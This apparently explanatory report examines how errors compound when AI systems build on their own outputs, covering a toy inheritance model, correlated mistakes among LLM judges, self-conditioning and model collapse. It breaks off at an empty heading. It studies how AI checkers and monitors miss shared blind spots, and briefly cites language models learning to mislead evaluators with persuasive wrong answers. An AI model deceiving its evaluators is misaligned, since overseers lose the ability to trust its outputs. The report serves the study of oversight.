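# Cascading Misalignment in AI Systems That Build on Their Own Output

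## What is cascading misalignment, and where does the idea come from?

Cascading misalignment occurs when an AI system builds on its own earlier work and a flaw in that work grows. Such a system produces papers, code, datasets or policy advice, then uses them as material for later work. If an early piece contains a mistake or bias, later pieces can inherit it and add to it. After enough rounds, the system may produce false scientific findings or biased policies that look well supported. A 2025 position paper on the safety of open-ended AI, which is roughly AI that keeps producing new things without a fixed goal, introduced the term and presented the idea as a conjecture.

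In an invented example, an AI scientist system (software that carries out research from hypothesis to written paper with little human help) uses data on 400 patients to look for blood proteins that predict a disease. It picks the 20 proteins that best separate the sick from the healthy across all 400, and then splits the patients into a training group and a test group. It should have split the patients first. Because it used the test patients' data to choose the proteins, the test is no longer fair, and the system reports 80% accuracy where a clean split would have given 60%. It saves the result in its archive as a 20-protein panel that detects the disease.

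Three later studies draw on that entry. One looks for a biological mechanism that connects the proteins to the disease and finds one, which is weak evidence because biology offers many plausible mechanisms. Another has blood samples from 5,000 people but no diagnoses, so it uses the panel to label them sick or healthy, trains a new classifier on those labels, and reports that the classifier agrees with the panel. The last study pools everything and recommends screening the whole population. Anyone who reads only that paper will see the panel, the mechanism and the large second sample as three separate lines of support, although all of them depend on the same bad split. An overstated accuracy in 400 patients has led to a recommendation that affects millions.

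An *artifact* is anything a system produces and can use again. In the example, the artifacts include the papers, the archive entry, the panel and the 5,000 labels. A *generation* is one round in which the system makes new artifacts from earlier ones. The panel belongs to the first generation, the mechanism and the labelled samples to the second, and the screening advice to the third. A reader of the screening advice would have to go back two generations and redo the split to find the mistake, and nothing in the advice would prompt them to do so.

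### Open-ended systems

Researchers raised this worry about open-ended systems. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system open-ended if an observer finds its output both novel and learnable. In their informal example, which is close to the one above, the system is a research lab, the output is its papers, and the observer is a research student at another lab.

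Write the papers as X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on. After reading the first t of them, the student has a statistical model that predicts what a later paper, X_T, will contain. Let ℓ(t, T) be the error of that prediction, and let E stand for the average over whatever is random in the system. Novelty is then the condition that

for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

In words: if the student stops reading at paper t, then whichever later paper one picks, a still more surprising one will follow it. Learnability is the condition that

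for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

More reading always makes a given future paper easier to predict. Hughes and colleagues admit that "always" is rather strict, and suggest a looser version in which more reading rarely makes the prediction worse.

Two television examples show why the definition requires both novelty and learnability. The first set shows only static. Once the observer has learned the statistics of the static, nothing on the screen is new, so the set is learnable but doesn't stay novel. On the second set, someone keeps switching to a random channel unrelated to the previous ones. The observer keeps being surprised and never gets better at predicting what will appear.

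Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on the observer. Strong human players find the Go program AlphaGo open-ended because it kept discovering ways to beat them that they could then study, but an oracle who already knew perfect play would find nothing new in it. Hughes and colleagues argued in 2024 that large models trained on a fixed dataset were not open-ended, since an observer who can model the dataset eventually stops being surprised. They made exceptions for models that engineers retrain on new data, and for models that recombine ideas in their context with some outside measure of whether the results are valid.

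Neither condition requires the system's output to be true. The protein system could satisfy both, with each paper surprising the student and making later ones easier to anticipate, even though the panel is worthless. Hughes and colleagues deal with this outside the definition, by requiring that a system on the way to superhuman intelligence create, refute and refine its knowledge "in interaction with a source of evidence". Whether errors last will depend heavily on how good that source is and how often the system consults it.

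A cascade can also occur in a system that is not open-ended, as long as the system reuses its own output. For example, an AI office assistant that condenses its own notes every night is not open-ended in this sense, but it can pass a mistake from one summary to the next.

### How the claim took shape

In most machine learning, an engineer writes down an objective and an algorithm optimises it. In open-ended search, the designer sets up conditions under which interesting things might emerge, much as a funding agency does for science, and has far less control over the results. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes this as a basic tension between creativity and control, and illustrates it with two imaginary societies pursuing the same technology. In the first, scientists work on whatever they like and publish all of it, including better ways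 to do harm. In the second, a central agency decides who works on what and who may know about it, and progress suffers badly.

Ecoffet and colleagues also wrote that even subtle changes in a system's starting conditions can "ripple through" everything that follows. This is close to the later idea of a cascade, except that the effects have no preferred direction, so a small early change might make the eventual products worse, better, or just different. They allowed that open-ended search may contain regularities that make its results predictable. Their evidence from biology is mixed. Breeders tamed foxes in about 30 generations, while cane toads released in Australia caused severe ecological damage and had no effect on the problem they were meant to solve. Ecoffet and colleagues proposed, but did not run, an experiment in which a search is forked partway through into copies with different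 random seeds to see how far the copies drift apart. They said they had few confident recommendations to offer.

Hughes and colleagues mapped how knowledge moves between people and machines. One arrow on the map shows AI building on AI knowledge, and an inherited flaw would pass along that arrow. They used the map to mark where designers could add safety methods, and did not try to trace an error through it.

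The claim first appeared in February 2025, in the first version of a paper by five researchers at Microsoft and CISPA, a German research centre for information security. *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) lists "cascading misalignment" in the caption of its opening figure as a cause of catastrophic risk, along with unpredictability and difficulty of control. In a passage on traceability, the researchers write that small changes in artifacts can set off a "negative cascading effect" and take a system off its intended course, which adds a harmful direction to the ripple described in 2020. Their central claim, under a heading about the reshaping of human values, is that cascading effects may make outputs "initially, and then increasingly, misaligned", producing, for example, false scientific findings and biased policies.

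Sheth and colleagues didn't support that sentence with an experiment or simulation, or estimate how much worse the outputs would get or how fast. This is fair enough for a position paper, which is meant to argue that a question deserves work, and they presented theirs at a workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, where researchers often raise such questions. But in 2025, "and then increasingly" was a guess about an empirical trend.

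Sheth and colleagues revised the paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2026, under the title *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*. The revised passage starts from a more concrete problem, that language models may learn to mislead their evaluators with persuasive but wrong answers. They write that in open-ended systems, cascading effects can amplify such behaviour and lead to the "gradual normalization of inaccurate scientific claims, biased policies, or deceptive practices".

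"Amplify" keeps the idea of growth, but "normalization" is a different outcome from the one in the first version, which described outputs becoming increasingly misaligned. Misaligned outputs can become normal without getting worse if the people around them stop objecting. For example, a steady 5% rate of false papers could become normal without any paper being worse than the last. The new wording is probably easier to defend, and harder to test by looking at the artifacts alone.

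The revision adds some real-world figures on OpenClaw, an AI agent with a community registry of add-on skills. Within 60 days of its launch, it reportedly passed 300,000 users and the registry grew to more than 5,400 skills, while a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities. Sheth and colleagues use the case to argue that open-ended growth can outpace safety work. The case gives that argument some support, but it doesn't show one flawed skill giving rise to another. *What If AI Never Stops Learning?* (2026), ELLIS Institute Tübingen's announcement of the paper, also presents the central worry only as a possibility, saying that small errors "could compound over time".

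### What failed certification proves

The 2026 version also specifies that certification of alignment fails when an artifact passes the test now but a later artifact from the same system does not. The 2025 version made the same point informally, with the remark that tests of an evolving system go out of date.

This is a sound warning against testing once and then relaxing, but it does not establish that errors grow. A system could make every artifact from scratch, so that nothing passes from one to the next, and improve steadily, so that the chance of a flaw in its nth artifact is 1/n. The chance that artifacts 101 to 10,000 are all sound is then 100/101 × 101/102 × ... × 9,999/10,000, which cancels to 100/10,000, or 1%. A certificate issued after the hundredth artifact is therefore 99% likely to fail by the ten-thousandth, even though the system keeps improving and inherits nothing.

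The novelty condition does not close this gap. Sheth and colleagues conclude from it that an open-ended system will always produce some later artifact that the observer had given a lower probability. This is an obstacle to risk assessment, because people cannot inspect in advance what they cannot foresee. But an improbable artifact, such as a correct proof of an old conjecture, need not be bad.

The condition leaves out how flaws are inherited. To predict a cascade, we need to know how much more likely a flaw becomes in an artifact whose sources already have one, whether the flaw gets bigger along the way, and how often somebody catches it first. The protein example looks so convincing because it assumes all of this. If I changed the example so that the second study obtained real diagnoses for its 5,000 people, the chain would stop there.

 

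### Error, bias and unwanted goals

"Misalignment" has more than one meaning in this literature. Sheth and colleagues define alignment as a match between the goals an AI system pursues and those of its designers. But the examples in their cascade claim are false findings and biased policies, which are flaws in documents. A system with good goals can still publish a false finding such as the protein panel.

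The panel is a factual error, so one well-run replication would expose it. Bias is harder to detect in any single artifact. Suppose a system advises a city on where to build clinics, and most of its records come from districts that already have them. Each recommendation may be defensible and its numbers correct, and the bias becomes visible only when someone compares fifty recommendations and checks which districts keep missing out.

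An unwanted goal is in the system that produces the work. Ecoffet and colleagues use three terms to explain how one arises: the *ideal objective* is what the designer has in mind, the *explicit incentives* are what the search process rewards, and the *agent incentives* are what the resulting agents pursue. Evolution, for example, rewarded survival and reproduction and produced creatures with hunger, which served that end well until food became plentiful. In a research system, the ideal objective might be true findings and the explicit incentive the approval of an automated reviewer. An agent shaped by that reviewer could come to favour whatever analysis gives a clean positive result. Retracting one of its papers would do little, because the agent would still have the tendency that produced the paper.

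Ecoffet and colleagues argue that much of what people value exists because humans drifted away from what evolution rewarded, and that some designers of open-ended systems may want a similar drift. Calling a system "increasingly misaligned" therefore requires saying what it is misaligned with. Factual errors are judged against the state of the world, but goals are judged against somebody's intentions, which can be vague or can change.

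A cascade also differs from a hallucination, which is a false statement that a language model produces without any basis. A hallucination is a single event, but it can start a cascade if later work uses it as a premise. This can happen when an invented citation is saved in an archive rather than left in a chat that the user closes. A cascade can also start with an ordinary mistake in method that human researchers make too, such as choosing the proteins before splitting the patients.

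Deliberate deception means trying to make someone believe something false. It could start a cascade, and the 2026 wording lists deceptive practices among the things that might become normal. But no step in the protein example involves deception. A monitor that searched the system's reasoning for lies or hidden intentions would find none in any of the four studies, and the advice to screen the population would still be issued.

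## When does an early error grow, and when does it die out?

Whether an early error spreads depends mainly on how often new flaws appear, how many earlier artifacts each new artifact relies on, and how often someone repairs a flaw before the next round of work. The small model below, made for this report, illustrates how these quantities interact. It has not been fitted to data, so its percentages are not forecasts for real systems.

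### A model of inherited flaws

Let x be the share of flawed artifacts in one generation. To make a new artifact, the system relies on k artifacts that it picks at random from that generation, and if any of them is flawed, the new one is flawed too. The chance that all k are sound is (1 − x)^k. Even with sound sources, the system adds a flaw of its own with probability m, so the new artifact comes out sound with probability (1 − m)(1 − x)^k. A checker then finds and repairs a fraction c of the flawed artifacts before anything uses them again. This fraction is the *catch rate*. The share of flawed artifacts in the next generation is

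next x = (1 − c)[1 − (1 − m)(1 − x)^k].

Suppose m is 5% and the system starts with sound material. If each artifact relies on one earlier artifact and nobody checks anything (k = 1, c = 0), the sound share shrinks by a twentieth every generation. After 10 generations 40% of the artifacts are flawed, and after 20 generations 64% are. The flawed share grows even though m stays at 5%, because nothing removes existing flaws.

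If a checker catches only half of the flaws, the flawed share instead settles near 4.8%, because an inherited flaw has to get past the checker again in every generation. Only one in 32 gets past five times.

Now let each artifact rely on three earlier ones, with the same checker. The flawed share reaches 38% within ten generations and settles near 39%. To see why, take the early stage, when x is small. Then (1 − x)^k is close to 1 − kx, and the equation is roughly

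next x ≈ (1 − c)(m + kx).

Each flawed artifact leads to about k(1 − c) flawed artifacts in the next generation. If that number is below 1, inherited flaws die out and only a background of new ones remains, but if it is above 1, they spread, as an infection does when each patient infects more than one other person. With a 50% catch rate (c = 0.5), the number is 0.5 for k = 1 and 1.5 for k = 3.

The table gives the share of flawed artifacts in the long run, with m still at 5%.

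| Earlier artifacts each new one relies on | No checks | Catch rate 50% | Catch rate 80% | Catch rate 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 4.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 100% | 39% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 100% | 50% | 17% | 0.5% |

Above the threshold, making fewer new mistakes barely reduces the flawed share. With k = 3 and a 50% catch rate, if a few artifacts are flawed at the start, the flawed share settles at 38% even when m is zero and the system never makes another mistake, because the old flaws keep spreading to new artifacts. If the catch rate rises to 80%, the old flaws die out, and the flawed share settles at only 2.3% even with m back at 5%.

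The model overstates the inheritance of flaws in at least one way. A paper may cite thirty others but depend on only two, and a flaw in a source doesn't always damage what people build on it. If a flaw passes on only half the time, six sources have roughly the same effect near the threshold as three that always pass flaws on. The model also treats one bad premise as enough to spoil the result. This suits a proof or a data pipeline, but not a review that averages ten studies. In such a review, more sources can make the result safer, because one bad study shifts the average by a tenth of its own error and may stand out against the other nine.

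The model counts flawed artifacts but doesn't measure how bad each flaw is, so it can't represent model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models lose rare cases and then accuracy. It also gives every flaw the same chance of being found, which is probably its least realistic assumption.

### Flaws that get past the checker

Suppose the checker catches every new flaw except one kind, which makes up a fifth of all new flaws. With m at 5%, the system adds an invisible flaw to 1% of its artifacts per generation. If each artifact relies on one earlier artifact, the invisible flaws alone reach 18% of artifacts after 20 generations and about 40% after 50. If each relies on three, they reach 33% after four generations and 70% after five.

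This checker catches 80% of new flaws. A checker that caught 80% of every kind of flaw would hold the flawed share at 1.2% in the one-source case, as the table shows. So two checkers can score the same on a test set of new flaws but have very different effects over time, depending on whether each always misses the same ones. A *shared blind spot* is a kind of error that the maker and the checker both miss because they are built or trained alike.

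Flaws can also spread because the system selects for them. Most research systems discard weak results and build on the ones that score well. Such a rule would favor the protein panel in the earlier example, because the faulty split inflated its accuracy. Suppose the system is 1.5 times as likely to keep a flawed artifact as a sound one, each new artifact copies one that survived, and no new flaws appear. The ratio of flawed to sound artifacts then grows by half every generation. If 1% of artifacts are flawed at the start, 37% are flawed after ten generations.

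In this simple case, a catch rate above one third would reverse the growth, because 1.5 × (1 − c) would fall below 1. But the selection and the checking may depend on the same judgement. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) show how this happens when one language model marks another's answers, with the judge's own answers used as the key. When the judge gets a question wrong, it passes models that made the same mistake and fails models that answered correctly. As a result, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own provider, and underrated more accurate ones.

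*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found a similar preference when judges marked free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. The judge Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of the answers from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. If the small model was about as accurate in free text, about 59 of every 100 answers it gave were wrong, and the judge passed at least 30 of those. The judge would then have caught at most about half of the small model's wrong answers.

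Goel and colleagues found that, across nine judges, scores rose with the similarity between judge and model, even after controlling for accuracy. This is good evidence that judges can favour a weaker source that resembles them. The value of 1.5 in the illustration would require a judge to prefer wrong answers to right ones overall, which neither study found. The danger is concentrated on the questions that the judge itself gets wrong.

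### Does 99% reliability fail over 100 steps?

A popular argument says that long chains of AI work must fail, because an agent that is 99% reliable at each step has only a 0.99^100, or 37%, chance of getting through 100 steps without a mistake. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, set out the assumptions behind this calculation, which also appear in a 2023 talk by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. The chance of success has to be the same at every step and independent of the other steps, and the agent must never correct itself. Under those assumptions, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is

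H = ln(s) / ln(p),

where p is the accuracy per step. At 99%, the agent has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9% it has an even chance of completing 693, so the same formula that makes long tasks look hopeless also makes small gains in reliability very valuable.

The argument is the model above with k = 1, m = 1% and no checks. If a checker repairs half of the flaws at each step, the share of flawed results settles at about 1%, so the work at step 100 has a 99% chance of being sound. The pessimistic figure is due almost entirely to the assumption of no repair. Repair isn't always possible, though. An agent can rewrite a paragraph but can't always take back a payment or an email.

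The chance of finishing a task without error also depends on whether errors are independent. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 2% risk of error per step and the other half carry none. The average per-step reliability is still 99%, but the chance of completing a random 100-step task without error is 57%, because the mistakes cluster in the hard tasks.

Errors can also make further errors more likely, and Sinha and colleagues tested for this directly. They gave models a dictionary that mapped five-letter words to whole numbers. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in this test, which answered without reasoning first, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without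 an error.

The researchers scored each turn from the total the model had reached, even if that total was wrong, so an inherited mistake did not count against it again. Accuracy per turn still fell. One possible cause was the growing length of the conversation. To separate this from the effect of earlier mistakes, they rewrote the conversation so that a chosen fraction of the model's past answers were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The models did worse as that fraction rose. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but they also got worse when it had many. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*, and suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue error-filled text with more errors.

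A flawed history also raises m itself, which the simple model leaves out. This doesn't worsen the 37% figure, because a run without mistakes has none to imitate. But after the first error, it makes a run that might have recovered go further wrong.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught these models to solve the task instead of continuing the pattern, or that the models may have worked out each turn afresh because their earlier reasoning was no longer in view. Deleting old history also helped models that don't reason, but asking them to verify their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

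So self-conditioning is a fault of some models and some ways of using them, and it has known remedies. The experiment also used errors that a model could ignore, because it could still add the next number correctly to a wrong total. A research system that takes a false finding as its premise can't ignore the error in this way, however well it reasons.

### Random and systematic error

An error that appears in one run and not in the next is much easier to catch than one that appears every time. If a model gets a question wrong in 10% of runs, at random, the majority of three runs is wrong about 3% of the time. If it gives the same wrong answer in every run, no number of runs will reveal the problem. Statisticians call the part of an error that varies between runs *variance* and the consistent part *bias*, and write

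error = bias² + variance.

Choosing the proteins too early would count as bias in this sense if the system did it every time it analysed such data. Bias here doesn't have to involve unfairness.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured the two parts in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study done through Anthropic's research fellowship. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. They then calculated the fraction of the error that was variance, which they called "incoherence". Incoherence increased as the models reasoned longer or took more actions, a result that Hägele and colleagues call their most robust. Model size had no consistent effect. Larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions the trend was flat or reversed.

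They also tested whether repetition reduces error. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to group size, but bias did not change. This suggests that when a system builds on its own work, repeated runs can remove much of the random error but will still pass the systematic error on to later generations.

The study does not show that cascades are less of a danger on long tasks, even though most of the error there is random. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, RobertM objects that the fraction of error that is random doesn't measure the amount of error. A model can have a high share of random error because it makes very few systematic errors, or because it makes many random ones. The growth of invisible flaws depends on how many systematic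 errors there are, and in the illustration 1% was enough.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the link between longer reasoning and more scattered answers. Hägele and colleagues had tried to rule out difficulty as the cause by comparing long and short attempts at the same question. But on many questions, a short argument can plausibly lead to only one or two of the options, while a long one can lead to any of them. Answers from longer attempts would then scatter more because of how the questions are written, and we would learn little about the models from the result.

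In a reply under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one of the paper's researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and the researchers later revised the wording of their summary. The study measured whether a model makes the same error across separate attempts, not whether the errors within a single attempt are related. For cascades, the relationship between errors within an attempt matters just as much, because a system that makes a random mistake early on may treat it as a fact for the rest of the project and make consistent errors as a result.

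### How often do models make the same mistakes?

Using a different model as the checker only partly solves the problem of systematic error, because different models make the same mistakes far more often than chance would predict.

Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. On a harder set with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models using a measure that corrects for accuracy, so the trend doesn't arise merely because good models agree on the right answers.

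Both of those studies used older models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges choosing the better of two responses. On 400 pairs with trusted labels, the three were right 91–93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 would mean identical errors. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

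These figures allow a rough estimate of a catch rate. Suppose one of these models makes such a decision, another checks it, and each is wrong 8% of the time. If their errors were independent, the checker would catch 92% of the maker's mistakes. With a correlation of 0.56, it would catch about 40%. In the model of inherited flaws, a 92% catch rate keeps errors from spreading as long as each artifact relies on no more than 12 earlier ones. At 40%, errors spread if each artifact relies on just two. Choosing between two chatbot responses is very different from reviewing a scientific paper, so the 40% is only a hint of what a reviewer model would achieve. But the example does show that a checker's own accuracy is a poor guide to its catch rate.

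The same problem weakens a vote. Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth from the formula

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation of their errors. Their main panel consisted of five small open-weight models (models that anyone can download), each with two different prompts. The average correlation was 0.21, so the ten judges were worth about 3.5. The three frontier models were worth 1.4.

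Models also tend to fail on the same items in other tasks. In *FinGREAT* (2026), a test in which models classify passages from financial documents, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each failed on 35 of 483 passages, and they shared 27 of those failures. If their failures had been independent, they would have shared two or three. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) reports an average overlap of 52% between the errors of pairs of models in one labelling task, where independent errors would have given about 13%.

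*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Earlier research on human forecasters found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because everyone who gave an event a 20% chance will have an error in the same direction if it happens. The human figures come from different questions, so the size of the gap between models and humans is uncertain.

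### How much of the overlap is real?

Some of the shared errors may be errors in the answer key. If a label is wrong, every model that gives the right answer will appear to make the same mistake, and good models will do so most often. Hossain and colleagues checked for this by flipping up to 10% of the labels, and the correlation hardly changed. But they tested the panel of small models, which were wrong on more than a third of the pairs. For a model that is wrong on 8%, a few bad labels could account for much of the overlap. *FinGREAT* likewise leaves open whether the shared failures come from the training data, the models' behaviour or ambiguous passages.

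Test format can also contribute to the overlap in models' errors. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together, which might point to gaps in knowledge. Across 24 models, the strongest pattern beyond general skill was a preference for certain answer letters. The preference stayed with the letters when Ali rotated the options, and most of it came from one very small model. This is a reason to be cautious about multiple-choice results, but it can't explain the overlap among frontier models on other kinds of task.

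The measured overlap may be somewhat too high, and in any case models don't share all their blind spots. All 44 models in the test failed on only two of the 483 financial passages. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of frontier models and small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07. By the same rough arithmetic as before, a small model that is wrong a third of the time would catch a little over half of a frontier model's errors, more than another frontier model would. But it would also object to about a third of the frontier model's correct decisions, and somebody would have to separate the false alarms from the real errors.

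Whether a checker comes from a different company is a poor guide to whether it will help. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different providers and 0.40 between models from the same provider. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a better guide in how models write. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and used a file-compression program to estimate how much structure each pair of models shared. If one model's text helps the program compress another's, the two models probably construct their text in similar ways.

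They then compared these estimates with the models' wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. On a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance, agreement on wrong answers was 0.086 for the pairs that built their text most differently and 0.167 for the most similar pairs. Similarity in the meaning of the text had almost no relation to shared errors on its own. The method could help someone choose a checker without a large set of trusted answers, but the association was modest, and even the most different pairs agreed on wrong answers more often than chance.

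## What happens when models are trained on the output of earlier models?

In the cases covered so far, flaws passed from one artifact to the next while the model stayed the same. When engineers train a new model on the output of earlier ones, a flaw can enter the new model and affect everything it produces. The best-known example is model collapse, in which models lose rare cases and then accuracy. Researchers agree that it happens under some conditions but disagree about how closely those conditions resemble real training.

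### Why the spread shrinks

Suppose the adults in a town are 170 cm tall on average, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 10 cm. A statistician measures 20 of them and fits a normal distribution, or bell curve, to their heights. The curve is a very small generative model, because she can draw as many made-up heights from it as she likes. She draws 20, throws the real measurements away, fits a new curve to the made-up heights, and repeats the process.

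The average drifts with each fit. Twenty people rarely average exactly 170 cm, so the first fit will typically be off by about 10/√20, or 2.2 cm. The second fit differs from the first by a similar amount, and nothing corrects it towards the real town's average.

The spread also shrinks. The usual formula for the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is right on average, so each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1. But the product of many such factors is usually below 1. For example, a 20% rise followed by a 20% fall leaves the variance at 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of its starting value. With samples of 20, the variance typically falls by about 5% per generation. After 100 generations, the standard deviation is typically about 0.7 cm, and everybody in the made-up town is almost the same height. Larger samples slow this loss but don't stop it. With samples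 of 1,000, the same loss takes more than 5,000 generations.

Rare items can vanish much sooner. If a word makes up a fraction p of all text, the chance that a random sample of M words doesn't include it is (1 − p)^M. For example, a word that makes up a thousandth of the text has a 37% chance of being absent from a thousand-word sample. If it is absent, a model that only counts words will give it a probability of zero, and no later model in the line can recover it.

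*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that in the bell-curve case with a fixed sample size, the spread goes to zero with certainty and the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) points out that this distance grows without limit because the distribution's average wanders, not because the spread is lost. The expected distance also averages over many imagined repetitions, including a few in which the spread happened to grow. Developers usually train one line of models, so *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for asking what happens in a single run.

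### The experiment with a language model

Shumailov and colleagues also tested OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on Wikipedia articles cut into blocks of 64 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then wrote a continuation of every block, and the next model trained on those continuations. The researchers measured each generation's perplexity, or how badly it predicts text, on real articles.

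Fine-tuning on the real articles cut perplexity from 115 to 34. Later generations that trained on no real articles did worse. Schaeffer and colleagues read the graphs as showing that perplexity rose, fell back a little, and settled 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance declined only slightly.

The later models wrote more text to which the first model would have assigned a very high probability, and also some text that it would never have written. The ninth-generation model continued a prompt about the builders of medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When Shumailov and colleagues penalised repetition, the perplexity doubled.

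They generated text with beam search, which probably made the narrowing worse. Beam search looks for the most likely continuation, so it leaves out unlikely text by design as well as by chance. This loss matters because, as they warn, low-probability events are often relevant to marginalised groups.

### Keeping the original data

An early version of this work had circulated since 2023, and Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) published a reply, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, before the final version appeared. They objected that such experiments discard the old data in every round, while on the internet new text is added to the old.

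The researchers trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on a collection of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written these stories, so even the original data came from AI. After each round, the latest model wrote a new collection of the same size. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the error on held-out stories rose for every model. When the researchers added the new stories to the old ones, the error stayed level or fell. Adding stories also gives later models more data, so the researchers ran a control with ever larger sets of purely generated stories. The models still got worse, but more slowly than when the sets stayed the same size.

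A simple mathematical case shows why. Suppose each model is a linear regression with d inputs, fitted to T examples per round with noise of variance σ². The expected error after n rounds is

replacing: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

accumulating: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/n²).

The sum in the second line never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 rounds, the error is 100 times the first model's if each round replaces the data, but less than 1.64 times if the data accumulates. Round i supplies only 1/i of the data accumulated by then, so its noise has 1/i of the effect, which becomes 1/i² when the error is squared.

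Accumulation worked less well for images. In models that generate faces, the error kept rising slowly even though the real photographs stayed in the training set, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. So the average error can stay low while less common features disappear.

The bound also assumes that the errors are random. Suppose the statistician keeps every height she has collected, but her method for drawing new ones always adds 1 cm. Round i then raises the overall average by 1/i cm, and the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... grows without limit. The drift is slow, about 4 cm after 100 rounds, but keeping the original data does not stop it.

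### How much real data is enough?

Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. Under one, any loss compared with training on real data counts as collapse, and under another, the error has to grow without limit. An image model whose error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off would therefore have collapsed under the first definition but not the second. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the catastrophic forecasts mostly rely on unrealistic set-ups, such as deleting all earlier data, but they consider the loss of rare cases a real threat.

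*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, but in *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025), models kept their performance over one to three rounds when 10–20% of their training data was synthetic. Both claims can be true, because a model can do slightly worse than one trained on real data and still do well, and three rounds may be too few for collapse to appear. Scale may not solve the problem, since *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) cites several studies in which larger models and datasets made collapse worse.

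*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) analyses a case closer to collecting data from the web, where fresh real data and generated data arrive together and nobody can tell them apart. It again fits a bell curve and keeps all earlier data. If a fixed share of every new batch is real, however small, the fitted curve converges on the true one. Even a shrinking share is enough if it shrinks slowly. With batches of equal size, a real share of about 1/ln t in round t works, but 1/√t falls too fast.

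The error can shrink very slowly when most of the new data is generated. As long as less than half of it is generated, halving the squared error of the average takes about twice as much data, as with purely real data. At 90% generated it takes 32 times as much, and at 99% about 10¹⁵ times. A research system that writes almost all of its own archive would therefore get very little practical help from the guarantee.

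Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image generator on mixtures of real and generated photographs. Every model trained on a mixture with fresh real images improved on the first model, but when the generated share was large, the improvement eventually stopped. The theory does not predict this plateau, and they suggest that their simple model and training method may be responsible.

Their guarantee also assumes that errors are random. Fresh real data limits a systematic error but doesn't remove it. If the faulty method from the height example supplies a share g of each new batch and real measurements supply the rest, the average eventually settles g/(1 − g) cm too high, which is 1 cm when half of the new data is generated and 9 cm when 90% is.

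### Filtering with a verifier

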